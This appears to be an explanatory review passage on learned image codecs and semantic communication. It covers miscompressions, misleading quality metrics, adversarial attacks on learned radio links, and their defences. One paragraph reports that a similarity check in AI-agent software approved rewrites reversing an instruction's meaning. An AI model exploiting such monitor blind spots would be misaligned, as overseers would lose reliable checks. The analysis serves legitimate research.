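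He discovered the errors because the scanned numbers were inconsistent. A small room was labeled with a larger floor area than the much larger room beside it, and the figures in the cost table were not in ascending order, as they should have been. Readers can make checks like these without the original, but only if they know a relation that the numbers must satisfy. He would have had no reason to suspect the false 85 if it had fitted the order of the table.

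### The same fault in learned image codecs

A neural image codec replaces hand-designed compression steps with a trained encoder and decoder. Training balances file size against image distortion. Some recent codecs are also trained to produce realistic-looking images, and their generative decoders can fill in plausible detail that the file does not contain.

In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) compressed a photograph containing the number 2264-7668 with HiFiC, a codec of this kind. The copy clearly showed 2254-7664, and Google's OCR service read the same wrong digits. A conventional JPEG of almost the same size made the number hard to read, and the visible damage would discourage anyone from relying on it. Hofer and Böhme call such errors miscompressions, meaning changes that would lead a person to describe a detail of the image differently. In other pictures, a car's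 brake lights went out, a cross vanished from a church tower and an 8 on a camera lens became a 6.

To find out how common this is, Hofer and Böhme (2025, *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*) selected 1,563 photographs and compressed each one with four of six codecs, at two settings per codec. The settings aimed at roughly 0.25 and 0.75 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour photograph. Over ten months, three trained labellers compared 10,828 compressed copies with their originals and marked 18,019 miscompressions.

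| Codec | Copies with a miscompression, low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, trained on MSE | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| Hyperprior, trained on a variant of SSIM | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| HiFiC | 69.2% | 23.9% |
| STF, trained on MSE | 62.8% | 25.7% |
| CDC | 49.4% | 20.1% |
| JPEG AI (draft standard) | 64.5% | 16.5% |

Using more bits greatly reduces these errors, but at the high setting five of the six codecs still altered something in at least 15% of the copies. The rates for ordinary photo collections are probably lower, because Hofer and Böhme first removed 912 pictures that lacked people, text, buildings or other details likely to matter. The judgements are also subjective. In a trial on 50 images, the three labellers agreed 58% of the time on whether an image contained any miscompression.

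The Hyperprior version trained on squared error had the lowest rate at both settings, but the STF models, trained on the same measure, had the highest rate at the high setting. Training on squared error therefore does not reliably give a low rate. The comparison is also unfair because the codecs produced files of different sizes. HiFiC's two settings, for example, target only 0.14 and 0.45 bits per pixel. The labellers also ignored a change if visible damage around it would have led a viewer to expect one. A codec that blurs a digit beyond recognition can therefore score better than one that draws the wrong digit, although both lose the original digit.

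People also explain the two kinds of damage differently. Hofer and Böhme (*When the Codec Hallucinates*, 2026) showed 115 students original photographs beside their copies and asked about any differences they noticed. On a six-point scale, the students rated deliberate editing about one point more likely to be a cause for miscompressed copies than for the others, and accidental distortion 0.7 points less likely. The effects were reversed for JPEG copies. The students always had the original in view, so the study does not measure how often people would miss such a change without it.

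Common image scores can also favour sharp errors. *HalluGen* (2025), a study of image restoration, compared restored pictures containing false details with slightly blurred but correct ones. In its examples, which include photographs of industrial products, the pictures with false details scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

### Text and faces

OCR can measure damage to text directly. In *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same OCR program on about 3,000 document images and on their reconstructions by various autoencoders, then compared the two outputs character by character. They note that changing "orange" to "orango" lowers PSNR by less than 0.5 dB, although one letter in six is wrong.

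Across all the models, PSNR and text agreement rise together, from an agreement of 0.04 at 14 dB to 0.96 at 30 dB. PSNR is less useful for choosing between models of similar quality:

| Autoencoder | PSNR | SSIM | Text agreement (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 22.66 dB | 0.867 | 0.775 |
| Wan2.2 | 21.67 dB | 0.858 | 0.831 |
| Wan2.1 | 20.54 dB | 0.828 | 0.802 |

A developer who picked the model with the best PSNR or SSIM of these three would get the one that preserves the least text.

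Some codecs are designed to preserve text. In one example from *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025), OCR accuracy was 3% with an ordinary codec and 100% with a text-aware one at nearly the same file size, even though the ordinary codec kept more of the picture's overall detail. *TextBoost* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses an OCR program to read small lettering before compression, then sends the words and their positions to the decoder to guide it as it rebuilds the picture. This raised the text-recognition score by up to 60.6% at a comparable PSNR and file size. The system falls back on ordinary compression when no OCR result is available, but if the OCR program misreads a word with high confidence, the decoder could still draw the wrong word sharply.

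Faces can change in a similar way. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine neural codecs on small pictures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. With a representative codec, PSNR and SSIM were nearly identical for the four groups at every bit rate, but at low bit rates African faces came out with lighter skin. With another codec, at about 0.02 bits per pixel, people's ability to identify the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%. A trained classifier's accuracy fell further, partly because blur alone made it classify dark skin as lighter. Training the codecs on racially balanced pictures reduced the problem with one dataset but not with another.

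Newer video codecs still make such changes. *A Spatiotemporal Semantic Importance-Guided Unified Compression and Editing Framework for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) compares its own codec with two earlier generative codecs, GVC1D and YODA. These got the best LPIPS scores on some clips but visibly altered people's faces, though the examples were chosen to show the new codec's advantage.

In *Implications of Neural Compression to Scientific Images*, Cardenuto, Krinsky and colleagues had models answer questions about scientific images compressed with neural methods and look for regions copied and pasted within the same image. The subtle changes from compression did not significantly degrade performance on these tasks, but neither task necessarily depends on reading every digit correctly.

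## Semantic communication: how a learned link is trained and scored

The office scanners and most of the image codecs gave digits no more weight than the paper around them. Engineers who work on semantic communication try to design links that prioritize the data's meaning for a given task, so that this meaning arrives intact even if some bits or pixels do not. Sagduyu and colleagues, for example, trained their digit link with a loss that includes both task performance and pixel error.

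### Weaver's three levels

The idea of semantic communication is almost as old as information theory. *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949) divided communication into three problems. The technical problem (Level A) is whether the symbols arrive accurately, the semantic problem (Level B) is whether they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem (Level C) is whether the message changes the receiver's behavior as desired.

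Suppose an investor telegraphs a broker to sell her railway shares. Communication fails at Level A if the letters arrive garbled, at Level B if the broker thinks she means a different railway, and at Level C if he understands her but doesn't sell.

Shannon's theory covers Level A. Weaver compared it to a discreet telegraph clerk who accepts every message without paying attention to its meaning. He still expected the theory to help with the other two levels, and suggested adding a "semantic receiver" that would decode each message a second time to suit its audience. According to *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (2026), Levels B and C stayed largely outside mainstream engineering for most of the next seven decades because engineers lacked a tractable model. Neural networks provided one, since a trained encoder can turn a sentence or a picture into a short list of numbers that keeps the information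 a task needs.

Engineers planning 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, also have practical reasons to return to these levels. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) point out in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* that receivers are increasingly machines performing tasks. A robot gains little from a strong signal if the important objects in its scene description are corrupted. The volume of video and sensor data is also growing, while radio spectrum is scarce.

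*Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), a survey that covers satellite links, describes the "cliff effect", in which a conventional digital link fails abruptly when the signal drops below a threshold. The quality of a learned link can instead decline smoothly. This is usually an advantage, but it can make failure harder to notice. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* notes that a learned link can fail to convey the meaning while packet delivery and bit error rates still look acceptable.

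### Rebuilding the data or doing only the task

A semantic link may still rebuild the data at the receiver, while a task-oriented link may send only what the task needs. *More Interactions Make Communications More Efficient* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that needs the positions, speeds and intentions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, but not background textures or changes in lighting.

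Sending less is a problem if somebody later needs the rest. In *Semantic Communication for Task Execution and Data Reconstruction in Multi-View Scenarios*, Tillmann, Kankari and colleagues describe a production line whose sensors need only one bit to report whether a fault has occurred. But if the system misses a fault, an expert has to search the full sensor data to find it, and a new task may also need data that the old one did not.

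### From picture to radio signal and back

A conventional transmitter works in three steps. Source coding removes redundancy from the data, channel coding adds some back so that the receiver can correct errors, and modulation turns the resulting bits into a radio signal. Engineers usually design these steps separately. In joint source-channel coding, a single neural network learns to do the first two steps, and in the digit link it also does the modulation.

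The encoder sends its 40 numbers one per channel use, and the channel adds random noise to each. The decoder rebuilds the picture from the noisy numbers, and the classifier predicts the digit from the rebuilt picture.

Shannon's capacity formula limits how much such a link can carry. For one number with this kind of noise, the limit is

$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

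where *S*/*N* is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and 40 numbers can carry at most 20 bits. At 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger and the limit is 69 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so there is room for the answer, but nowhere near enough for every pixel. What the other bits describe depends on the training loss.

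### A loss for pixels and digits

Sagduyu and colleagues add a penalty to the pixel error:

$$\text{loss}=\mathrm{MSE}+0.2\,\max(0,\ \ell-\tau)$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the rebuilt pictures. For a single picture this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct digit. The threshold τ is the classifier's loss on clean pictures that have not gone through the channel.

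Suppose τ is 0.05. If the classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, ℓ is 0.105 and the penalty is 0.011. If the probability drops to 0.5, ℓ is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.129, almost seven times the link's usual MSE of 0.019. A few wrong pixels that make the classifier give 3 and 8 equal probability can therefore add more to the loss than all the pixel errors combined. Once the classifier does as well on the link's output as on clean pictures, the penalty is zero and further training only reduces the pixel error.

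The penalty is only useful if the classifier can read rebuilt pictures, which look different from clean ones. But nobody has any rebuilt pictures to train it on until the link exists. Sagduyu and colleagues get around this by training in rounds:

1. They train the classifier on clean pictures.
2. They train the encoder and decoder with the combined loss, using the current classifier.
3. They send pictures through the link and retrain the classifier on what comes out.
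4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with new data.

They report that this classifier identifies the digits more accurately than one trained only on clean pictures, and that accuracy rises with the SNR and the number of channel uses. The reconstruction errors for 40 channel uses and no attack are listed below, along with capacities calculated from Shannon's formula and FVE values that again use a uniform grey picture as the baseline.

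| SNR | Capacity per picture | MSE | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 20 bits | 0.026 | 0.73 |
| 3 dB | 32 bits | 0.021 | 0.78 |
| 5 dB | 41 bits | 0.019 | 0.80 |
| 8 dB | 57 bits | 0.017 | 0.82 |
| 10 dB | 69 bits | 0.016 | 0.83 |

More than tripling the capacity lowers the MSE by only 38%. The combined loss covers only the disturbances that occur in training and only the classifier trained alongside the link, and the MSE column does not show this weakness.

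### The information bottleneck

Sagduyu and colleagues keep the pixel error in their loss. The information bottleneck leaves it out. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* contrasts it with classical source coding, which minimises the distortion of a reconstruction. If *X* is the data, *Y* is what the receiver wants to know and *Z* is the code, the designer looks for the encoder that maximises

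$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

*I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information the code carries about the answer, and the second penalizes all information the code carries about the data, relevant or not, by β per bit.

For the handwritten digits with β set to 0.1, a code that contains only the digit carries 3.32 bits about the answer and 3.32 bits about the picture, so it scores 3.32 − 0.33 = 2.99. Adding ten bits about the slant and thickness of the strokes provides no new information about the digit and lowers the score to 1.99. The best code therefore omits them, although they would improve the reconstruction. For the signal made of a large part *a* and a small part *b*, where the receiver needs only the sign of *b*, the bottleneck uses its one bit to encode that sign, a code whose FVE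 was 0.6%.

Nobody can compute the first term directly for real pictures. Tillmann and colleagues derive the usual substitute. They train a classifier to predict the answer from the received signal. The uncertainty about the answer minus the classifier's cross-entropy is a lower limit on the mutual information between the two. With ten equally common digits and a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, the signal carries at least 3.02 bits about the digit. A poor classifier makes this limit loose, so a low value may mean that the information is missing or only that the classifier is poor.

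Training a code for a single task can greatly reduce the bits it needs. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024) looked for the lowest bit rate that left classification accuracy nearly unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, a code trained only for this task needed 0.0308 bits per pixel, or about 32 bits per photograph. A code meant to serve many tasks needed 0.5677, or about 581 bits per photograph. Some of this difference arises because the general-purpose code used a much smaller encoder that would fit on a device.

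Zheng and colleagues extend the bottleneck to video, where successive frames overlap. Their transmitter and receiver both keep a record of what has been sent, so the link can leave out task information the receiver already has.

### What reconstruction costs the task

A designer who wants the receiver to both reconstruct a picture and classify it has to divide the same few channel uses between the two tasks. Tillmann and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 photographs. Four senders each saw a quarter of the picture and had 50 channel uses at an SNR of 3 dB. The training objective weighted reconstruction by α and classification by 1 − α.

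With MSE as the reconstruction loss and a small α, the rebuilt pictures had a PSNR of about 14 dB. Raising α to 0.9 improved this to about 18 dB, which cuts the MSE by more than half, while accuracy stayed at about 0.7. At α = 1, which trains on reconstruction alone, the pictures improved further but accuracy fell to about 0.5. Tillmann and colleagues had frozen the encoders and trained a new classifier on the received signals, so the drop means the code itself had become less useful for the task, not that the classifier was outdated.

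Changing the reconstruction loss to a mix of MSE and SSIM, with α at 0.75, raised SSIM from 0.42 to 0.6 but left accuracy at 0.7 and PSNR at 18 dB.

Their classifier takes the received signal as input, while the one in the digit link takes the rebuilt picture. Rebuilding the picture first cannot add information about the answer and may lose some, but it produces something that people and existing software can use.

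Wang, Yi and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Semantic Communication*, tried to get one code to serve both purposes without using any category labels to train the encoder. They combined MSE with a term that maximises the mutual information between the code and the picture, and fitted a separate classifier afterwards. Giving this term more weight raised accuracy and lowered PSNR. In an adaptive version that drops less useful parts of the code, changing the channel had a different effect:

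| SNR | PSNR | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 20.17 dB | 53.9% |
| 12 dB | 25.90 dB | 65.6% |
| 21 dB | 26.72 dB | 65.9% |

Here PSNR and accuracy rise together, because a cleaner channel helps both. A developer who compares two designs on PSNR could still pick the wrong one, as with the autoencoders for document images. Sharing the code also lowers classification accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that systems built only for classification exceed 85% accuracy.

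### Scoring text by matching words

Text links need a different measure because one sentence can't be subtracted from another. A common one is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many words and short word sequences in the received sentence also occur in the original, and lowers the score if the received sentence is too short.

Suppose a hospital sends "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" and the link delivers "now" instead of "not". Six of the seven words match, but the meaning is reversed. Another link delivers a correct paraphrase.

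| Received sentence | Matching words | BLEU, single words and pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patient is now allergic to penicillin | 6 of 7 | 0.76 | reversed |
| the patient has no allergy to penicillin | 4 of 7 | 0.44 | kept |

The usual version of BLEU also counts sequences of three and four words. Without smoothing, both sentences score zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the original.

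### Sentence embeddings and negation

To give paraphrases their due, developers compare sentence embeddings. A language model such as BERT turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s,\hat s)=\frac{B(s)\cdot B(\hat s)}{\lVert B(s)\rVert\,\lVert B(\hat s)\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. *Semantic Communication for 6G Networks* (2026) reports this score alongside BLEU and treats it as a measure of how well a sentence's meaning survives transmission.

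Other developers use it as the design goal. *Semantics-Aware Hierarchical Token Communication* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives words with similar embeddings similar bit patterns and spends more transmission power on the bits they share. An error in the remaining bits then usually produces a related word. At 3 dB, this method raised the average similarity from 0.206 to 0.279 on one dataset.

Embedding models learn from context, and words with opposite meanings tend to appear in the same contexts. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), this is why "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high similarity score. The same tendency could put "increase" and "decrease" in the same group in a scheme like that of Lee and colleagues, so that a small bit error would swap them.

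*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested the score in software for AI agents, which uses it to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The check was supposed to raise an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.9608. It also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every rewrite in the test.

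Frias explains that a reversal often changes one word, while a paraphrase changes most of them, and the score depends largely on wording. When the test pairs had equally similar wording, the two best embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So some embeddings do encode the difference. But the best threshold varied with the amount of shared wording, and no single threshold worked well. The tests used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator.

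This is a problem for a radio link, because a transmission error that changes a single word leaves the rest of the wording intact. Some engineers count a message as lost, a "semantic outage", if its similarity falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and the model Frias tested, the reversed drug instruction would count as delivered. Further training on negated sentences helps, though *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* found that it lowered performance on some other benchmarks.

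### Scoring what the receiver does with the text

A developer can also check specific content or let the receiver use the message. *Reinforcement-Learned Unequal Error Protection for Quantized Semantic Embeddings* (2026) combines cosine similarity with the share of names, dates, numbers and places that survive. This check would catch a wrong dose but miss the penicillin error, because "not" falls in none of these categories.

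*Robust Transmission of Punctured Text with Large Language Model-based Recovery* (2025) has a model answer questions about the received text and compares its accuracy with its accuracy on the original. This test would expose the error, but only if someone included a question about whether the patient is allergic.

In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade speech recognition errors by their consequences. The lowest tier is for errors that change only the expression, the middle tier for those that change how a listener takes the message, and the highest for those that change the final outcome, much like Weaver's Level C. Hearing "depart at fifty" for "depart at fifteen" changes only one word, but it also changes the departure time. They train a small model to grade errors this way, using examples built with the help of large language models, so its scores depend on how well those models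 judge consequences.

Tavakolian and colleagues find no agreed criterion of success for semantic links in general, because driving needs correct decisions, a video call needs a good picture and medicine needs correct diagnoses. Most of these scores also require the original message, which a receiver in normal operation does not have. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text, needs only the received sentence, but a wrong sentence such as "the patient is now allergic to penicillin" can score well because it is fluent. The sender could also transmit the original's embedding with the message, and the receiver could compare it with the embedding of the received sentence by cosine similarity, but that measure has the same weakness with negation.

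## Attacks that change the received meaning

Engineers train a semantic link with random noise in the channel so that it learns to tolerate it. An attacker can instead design a disturbance to cause damage. Sagduyu and colleagues give the example of security cameras that send pictures to a control centre, where a classifier looks for intruders. If the attacker can make the classifier miss an intruder while the picture still looks much like the original, an operator who checks only picture quality will not notice the attack.

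### At the camera, over the air, or both

They attacked their digit link at two points, with 40 channel uses and an SNR of 5 dB. An attacker at the camera alters the picture before it reaches the encoder, for example by placing a small object in view. An attacker over the air transmits a weak signal that reaches the receiver together with the real one. In both cases the attacker knows the trained networks and designs the disturbance to make the classifier fail.

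The camera attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 11%. It had a perturbation strength of 0.3, roughly how far each pixel value moves, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Attacks that had to produce one particular wrong digit succeeded less often, although they caused nearly the same reconstruction error.

Sagduyu and colleagues compared the chosen radio signal with ordinary jamming, which transmits Gaussian noise. The chosen signal greatly reduced accuracy even at low power, while jamming did so only when it was much stronger than the receiver's own noise. As with pixel errors, noise spreads over all directions, while an attacker can choose the harmful one. If the classifier's answer depended on only one direction in the space of the 40 transmitted numbers, a jammer would need about 40 times as much power for the same effect. Real networks respond to more than one direction, so the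 advantage is smaller.

The most effective attack altered both the input image and the radio signal. An image perturbation of strength 0.1 still had an effect after passing through the encoder and the channel, and the attacker then needed less radio power to push accuracy below a given level.

### How small is an error of 0.09?

Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can change the meaning while the reconstruction loss stays low. But the attack raised the loss from 0.019 to 0.09, almost five times its original value. Weakening the signal from 5 dB to 0 dB raised the loss by only 0.007, about a tenth as much as the attack did.

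The figure of 0.09 is also the square of 0.3. If every pixel moves by 0.3, the disturbed picture has an MSE of 0.09 before the link transmits anything. The match may be a coincidence, since the link adds its own errors and can't reproduce an arbitrary pattern of 784 changes from 40 numbers. Even so, a disturbance of strength 0.3 is not small when measured by MSE, which Sagduyu and colleagues use for the result.

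The attacked link also did barely better than a uniform grey picture, which has an MSE of 0.095. That value is the square of the pixels' standard deviation, 0.3081, as calculated on DeepLearning.AI's forum in *MNIST mean and std*. The comparison assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the forum's calculation. If they ran from −1 to 1, the grey picture would have an MSE of 0.38 and the attacked link an FVE of 0.76 instead of 0.05, but the link's error would still be almost five times the usual one.

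The experiment shows that a chosen disturbance can ruin the link's task, and that it needs far less power than random noise to do so over the air. But an engineer who had the originals and knew the usual error would have noticed the attack from the MSE alone. The combined attack might be a better example of a good reconstruction with the wrong meaning, since a strength of 0.1 changes the picture by an MSE of at most 0.01. However, Sagduyu and colleagues report no reconstruction error for it.

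### A changed digit or a confused classifier

The 11% accuracy also doesn't show what the received pictures looked like. The decoder may have produced clear but wrong digits, illegible smudges, or the right digits with a faint pattern that misled only this classifier. A classifier that labeled every picture "1" would also score 11%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s.

People can often still read a digit after a disturbance of this strength. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that would make people see a different digit, and showed the results to 40 readers. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the readers agreed on the same new digit. When no pixel's value could change by more than 0.3, an automated search succeeded for 21% of the pictures, and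 one of the researchers, editing by hand, succeeded for 26%.

The disturbances in the radio experiment were designed to fool a network, so a person looking at the picture at the camera would probably see fewer changed digits than a network would. The receiver, however, gets an image that the decoder produces from 40 noisy numbers, and the decoder was trained only to produce digits. If the disturbance moves those numbers towards the code for another digit, the decoder may produce a clear image of that digit.

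Having people and a separately trained classifier label the pictures could settle the question. Both should first label pictures from the undisturbed link, because a separate classifier might do poorly on rebuilt pictures in general.

| People see | The separate classifier sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The original digit | The original digit | Only the link's own classifier failed |
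| The original digit | A wrong digit | The disturbance misleads other classifiers too, but not people |
| A clear wrong digit | The same wrong digit | The link replaced the digit |
| Nothing legible | No better than guessing | The link destroyed the digit |

In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), Sagduyu and colleagues protect messages by having the transmitter add disturbances that reduce an eavesdropper's accuracy but leave the intended receiver's largely unchanged. The protection weakens as the eavesdropper's signal gets clearer.

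The choice of separate classifier matters because some classifiers miss real changes. Tramèr and colleagues tested several on altered pictures in which people now saw a different digit. With changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary classifier matched the human readers' answers 33% of the time, while a classifier trained to resist changes of that size never did. If the link had replaced a digit, the second classifier might still output the original one.

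### Replacing the transmitted code

Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, consider an attacker who can replace the code on its way from the sender to the receiver. Random changes to the code only produce blurred or noisy pictures, which a viewer would easily notice. Xi and Zhu instead edit the code so that the decoder produces a picture of whatever the attacker describes in a few words, so the sender might transmit a picture of a cat and the receiver see a tiger. One version of the attack uses an image-generating model, and another needs only the shared decoder and a model that compares pictures with text.

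Xi and Zhu tried this on four existing encoder-decoder pairs, over a link without transmission errors. The decoded pictures look natural and match the attacker's description, but Xi and Zhu give only examples, not success rates. They also call the edited codes hard to detect but do not test a detector.

A tiger differs from a cat in most of its pixels, so the reconstruction loss here is high. But the receiver can't compute the loss without the original. It can only check whether the picture is sharp and plausible, and a well-made replacement passes that check, as the wrong digits in the Xerox scans did.

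Xi and Zhu suggest protecting the code cryptographically. On a digital link, the sender can attach an authentication tag computed from the bits and a secret key, which lets the receiver detect any change in transit. This doesn't help against an attack at the camera, which happens before the sender computes the tag. It also doesn't carry over directly to links that transmit continuous values, like the one for digits, because noise alters those values even without an attacker and an ordinary tag requires an exact copy. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* also describes encryption and authentication as necessary but insufficient.

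### Poor pictures that still reveal the label

Engineers who want to keep a message private often judge a defence by how poor an eavesdropper's reconstruction is, assuming that a low PSNR or SSIM means little has leaked.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack*, tested this assumption on handwritten digits. Their eavesdropper intercepts the code and trains a network with squared error to rebuild the pictures. The researchers then check whether a separately trained classifier can recognize the digits in the rebuilt pictures.

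| System under attack | SSIM of the rebuilt pictures | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier defence, trained to spoil reconstruction | 0.175 | 78% |
| Their own system | 0.2 | 47% |

By SSIM, the earlier defence looks slightly more private, but it reveals many more of the digits. The classifier had also trained on rebuilt pictures, so the 78% measures what a well-prepared eavesdropper can extract, and people might recognise fewer digits. The 78% is more relevant to privacy than the human rate because the sender can't choose who eavesdrops.

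Their own system adds a controlled amount of noise to the code before transmission. The idea follows from channel capacity. Let *H*(*Y*) be the number of bits needed to name the answer, *H*(*X*) the number needed to reproduce the whole picture exactly, and *C* the capacity that the added noise leaves. The designer chooses the noise so that

$$H(Y)<C<H(X)$$

For the digits, *H*(*Y*) is only 3.32 bits, while *H*(*X*) is far larger, so the receiver can in principle learn the digit, but nobody can recover the exact picture. But the condition does not prevent an eavesdropper from getting a rough picture that shows the digit, or from decoding the digit directly if they know the task. At one noise level, the intended receiver read 84% of the digits without further processing, and the eavesdropper's pictures revealed 62%. A denoising network at the receiver improved its accuracy by up to 10% there,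 but it needs computation and adds delay.

### How much power an attacker needs

The 2022 experiment did not include a conventional link, so it can't show that learned links are easier to attack. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of link in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* and found that learned links were harder to attack. Their conventional link used a standard image compressor followed by an error-correcting code. They gave both kinds of link the same bandwidth, transmission power and channel, then looked for the weakest radio disturbance that would raise the reconstruction error to a fixed level.

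| Data | SNR | Attack power, learned link | Attack power, conventional link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 12 dB | 0.11 | 0.0075 | about 14 |
| Measurements of the radio channel | 10 dB | 0.5 | 0.031 | about 16 |

They attribute the advantage to the learned decoder's smoothness. Training with noise teaches the decoder to give similar outputs for similar signals, which keeps its Lipschitz constant *G* small. If *D*₀ is the squared error without an attack and *D*₁ the error the attacker wants to reach, the attacker needs a power of at least

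$$\rho\ge\frac{(\sqrt{D_1}-\sqrt{D_0})^2}{G^2}$$

For example, to raise the error from 0.01 to 0.09, the attacker needs a power of at least 0.04 if *G* is 1, or at least 0.01 if *G* is 2. On a conventional link, the attacker instead needs only enough power to make the error-correcting code fail, which can ruin the whole picture at once (the cliff effect).

The ratios depend on how good the attacks are. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack on the error-correcting code that needed about a third of the power of an alternative based on reinforcement learning. With the alternative, the ratio for photographs would have been about 5. A better attack on the learned link would also lower the ratio.

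More importantly, the comparison measures distortion, not whether the receiver can still do its task. For the photographs, an attack counted as successful at an MSE of about 0.03, a third of the value Sagduyu and colleagues called small. The two experiments used different pictures, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable, but neither marks the point where the receiver starts making mistakes.

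An attacker might need much less power to cause a wrong label than to degrade the picture, and the ranking of the two links could reverse. Until its error correction fails, a conventional link delivers exactly the same picture with or without the attacker, so a classifier gives the same label. A learned link has no such threshold, and even a weak disturbance can shift its output slightly. Whether that shift changes the label depends on its direction, which the power measurements do not capture.

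### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add disturbed examples to the training data along with the correct outputs. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a text link loses with this defence. They trained the link on speeches from the European Parliament and disturbed either the word embeddings or the encoder output inside the transmitter. They measured performance by single-word BLEU at an SNR of 9 dB.

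Without a defence, the score was 0.71 under an attack on the embeddings and 0.10 under an attack on the encoder output. Adversarial training changed the scores as follows:

| Trained against attacks on | No attack | Attack on the embeddings | Attack on the encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | −0.086 | +0.149 | +0.615 |
| Encoder output | −0.26 | −0.444 | +0.537 |

Training against attacks on the encoder output raised the score under such an attack from 0.10 to 0.64. But it lowered the score by 0.26 when there was no attack, and it made the link much worse than an undefended one if the attacker targeted the embeddings instead. Training against attacks on the embeddings was better in all three situations. Slim and colleagues also trained a link against both attacks at once, which kept most of the benefit and greatly reduced the harm from a mismatch. All of these scores count matching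 words, so they don't show whether the link preserved a word such as "not".

A designer can estimate where such a link is most vulnerable before simulating any attack. If an attacker can change each number by at most ε, the loss can rise by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to those numbers. Slim and colleagues computed this estimate from undisturbed sentences, and its ranking of the possible points of attack matched the ranking by damage they later measured.

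*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences for pictures and scores them on both PSNR and classification accuracy. Two encoders remove the parts of the code that are most sensitive to attack, then send different versions of the same picture, each with half the channel uses. The receiver gives more weight to the version that seems more reliable, then cleans the result with a denoising network, using more steps if the signal seems badly corrupted. On photographs in 100 categories with disturbances added before encoding, this raised accuracy by up to 38 percentage points over an undefended link and up to 13 over the best competing defence. PSNR improved by up to 9.5 dB.

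This cleaning needs no extra bandwidth, but it requires running two encoders and repeated denoising steps. Fallahreyhani and colleagues give no running times. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) models such cleaning, with more of it increasing both the receiver's energy use and the delay.

The accuracy gains may also be overstated, because the classifier that scores the pictures is the one whose loss helped train the link. Training may have fitted the link to this classifier in particular. Fallahreyhani and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the individual parts of the defence, and leave them to future work.

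A defence can also make the receiver more resistant to attack but worse at its task. When Slim and colleagues used their link to classify reviews as positive or negative, the receiver ended up giving the same answer for every sentence under three of the four defences. No attack can change that answer, but it is right only about half the time.

Tramèr and colleagues found a less obvious case in a digit classifier. Its developers had proved that it would label at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human readers only 63% of the time. On pictures altered by hand, it agreed with human readers only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it defines the right answer as the original label, even when people now see a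 different digit.

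## Medical scans rebuilt from partial data

A reconstruction can also lose important content when nobody is attacking it. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the loss could change a diagnosis. Some commercial scanners now measure only part of the data for each image and use a neural network to fill in the rest.

### Why scanners skip measurements

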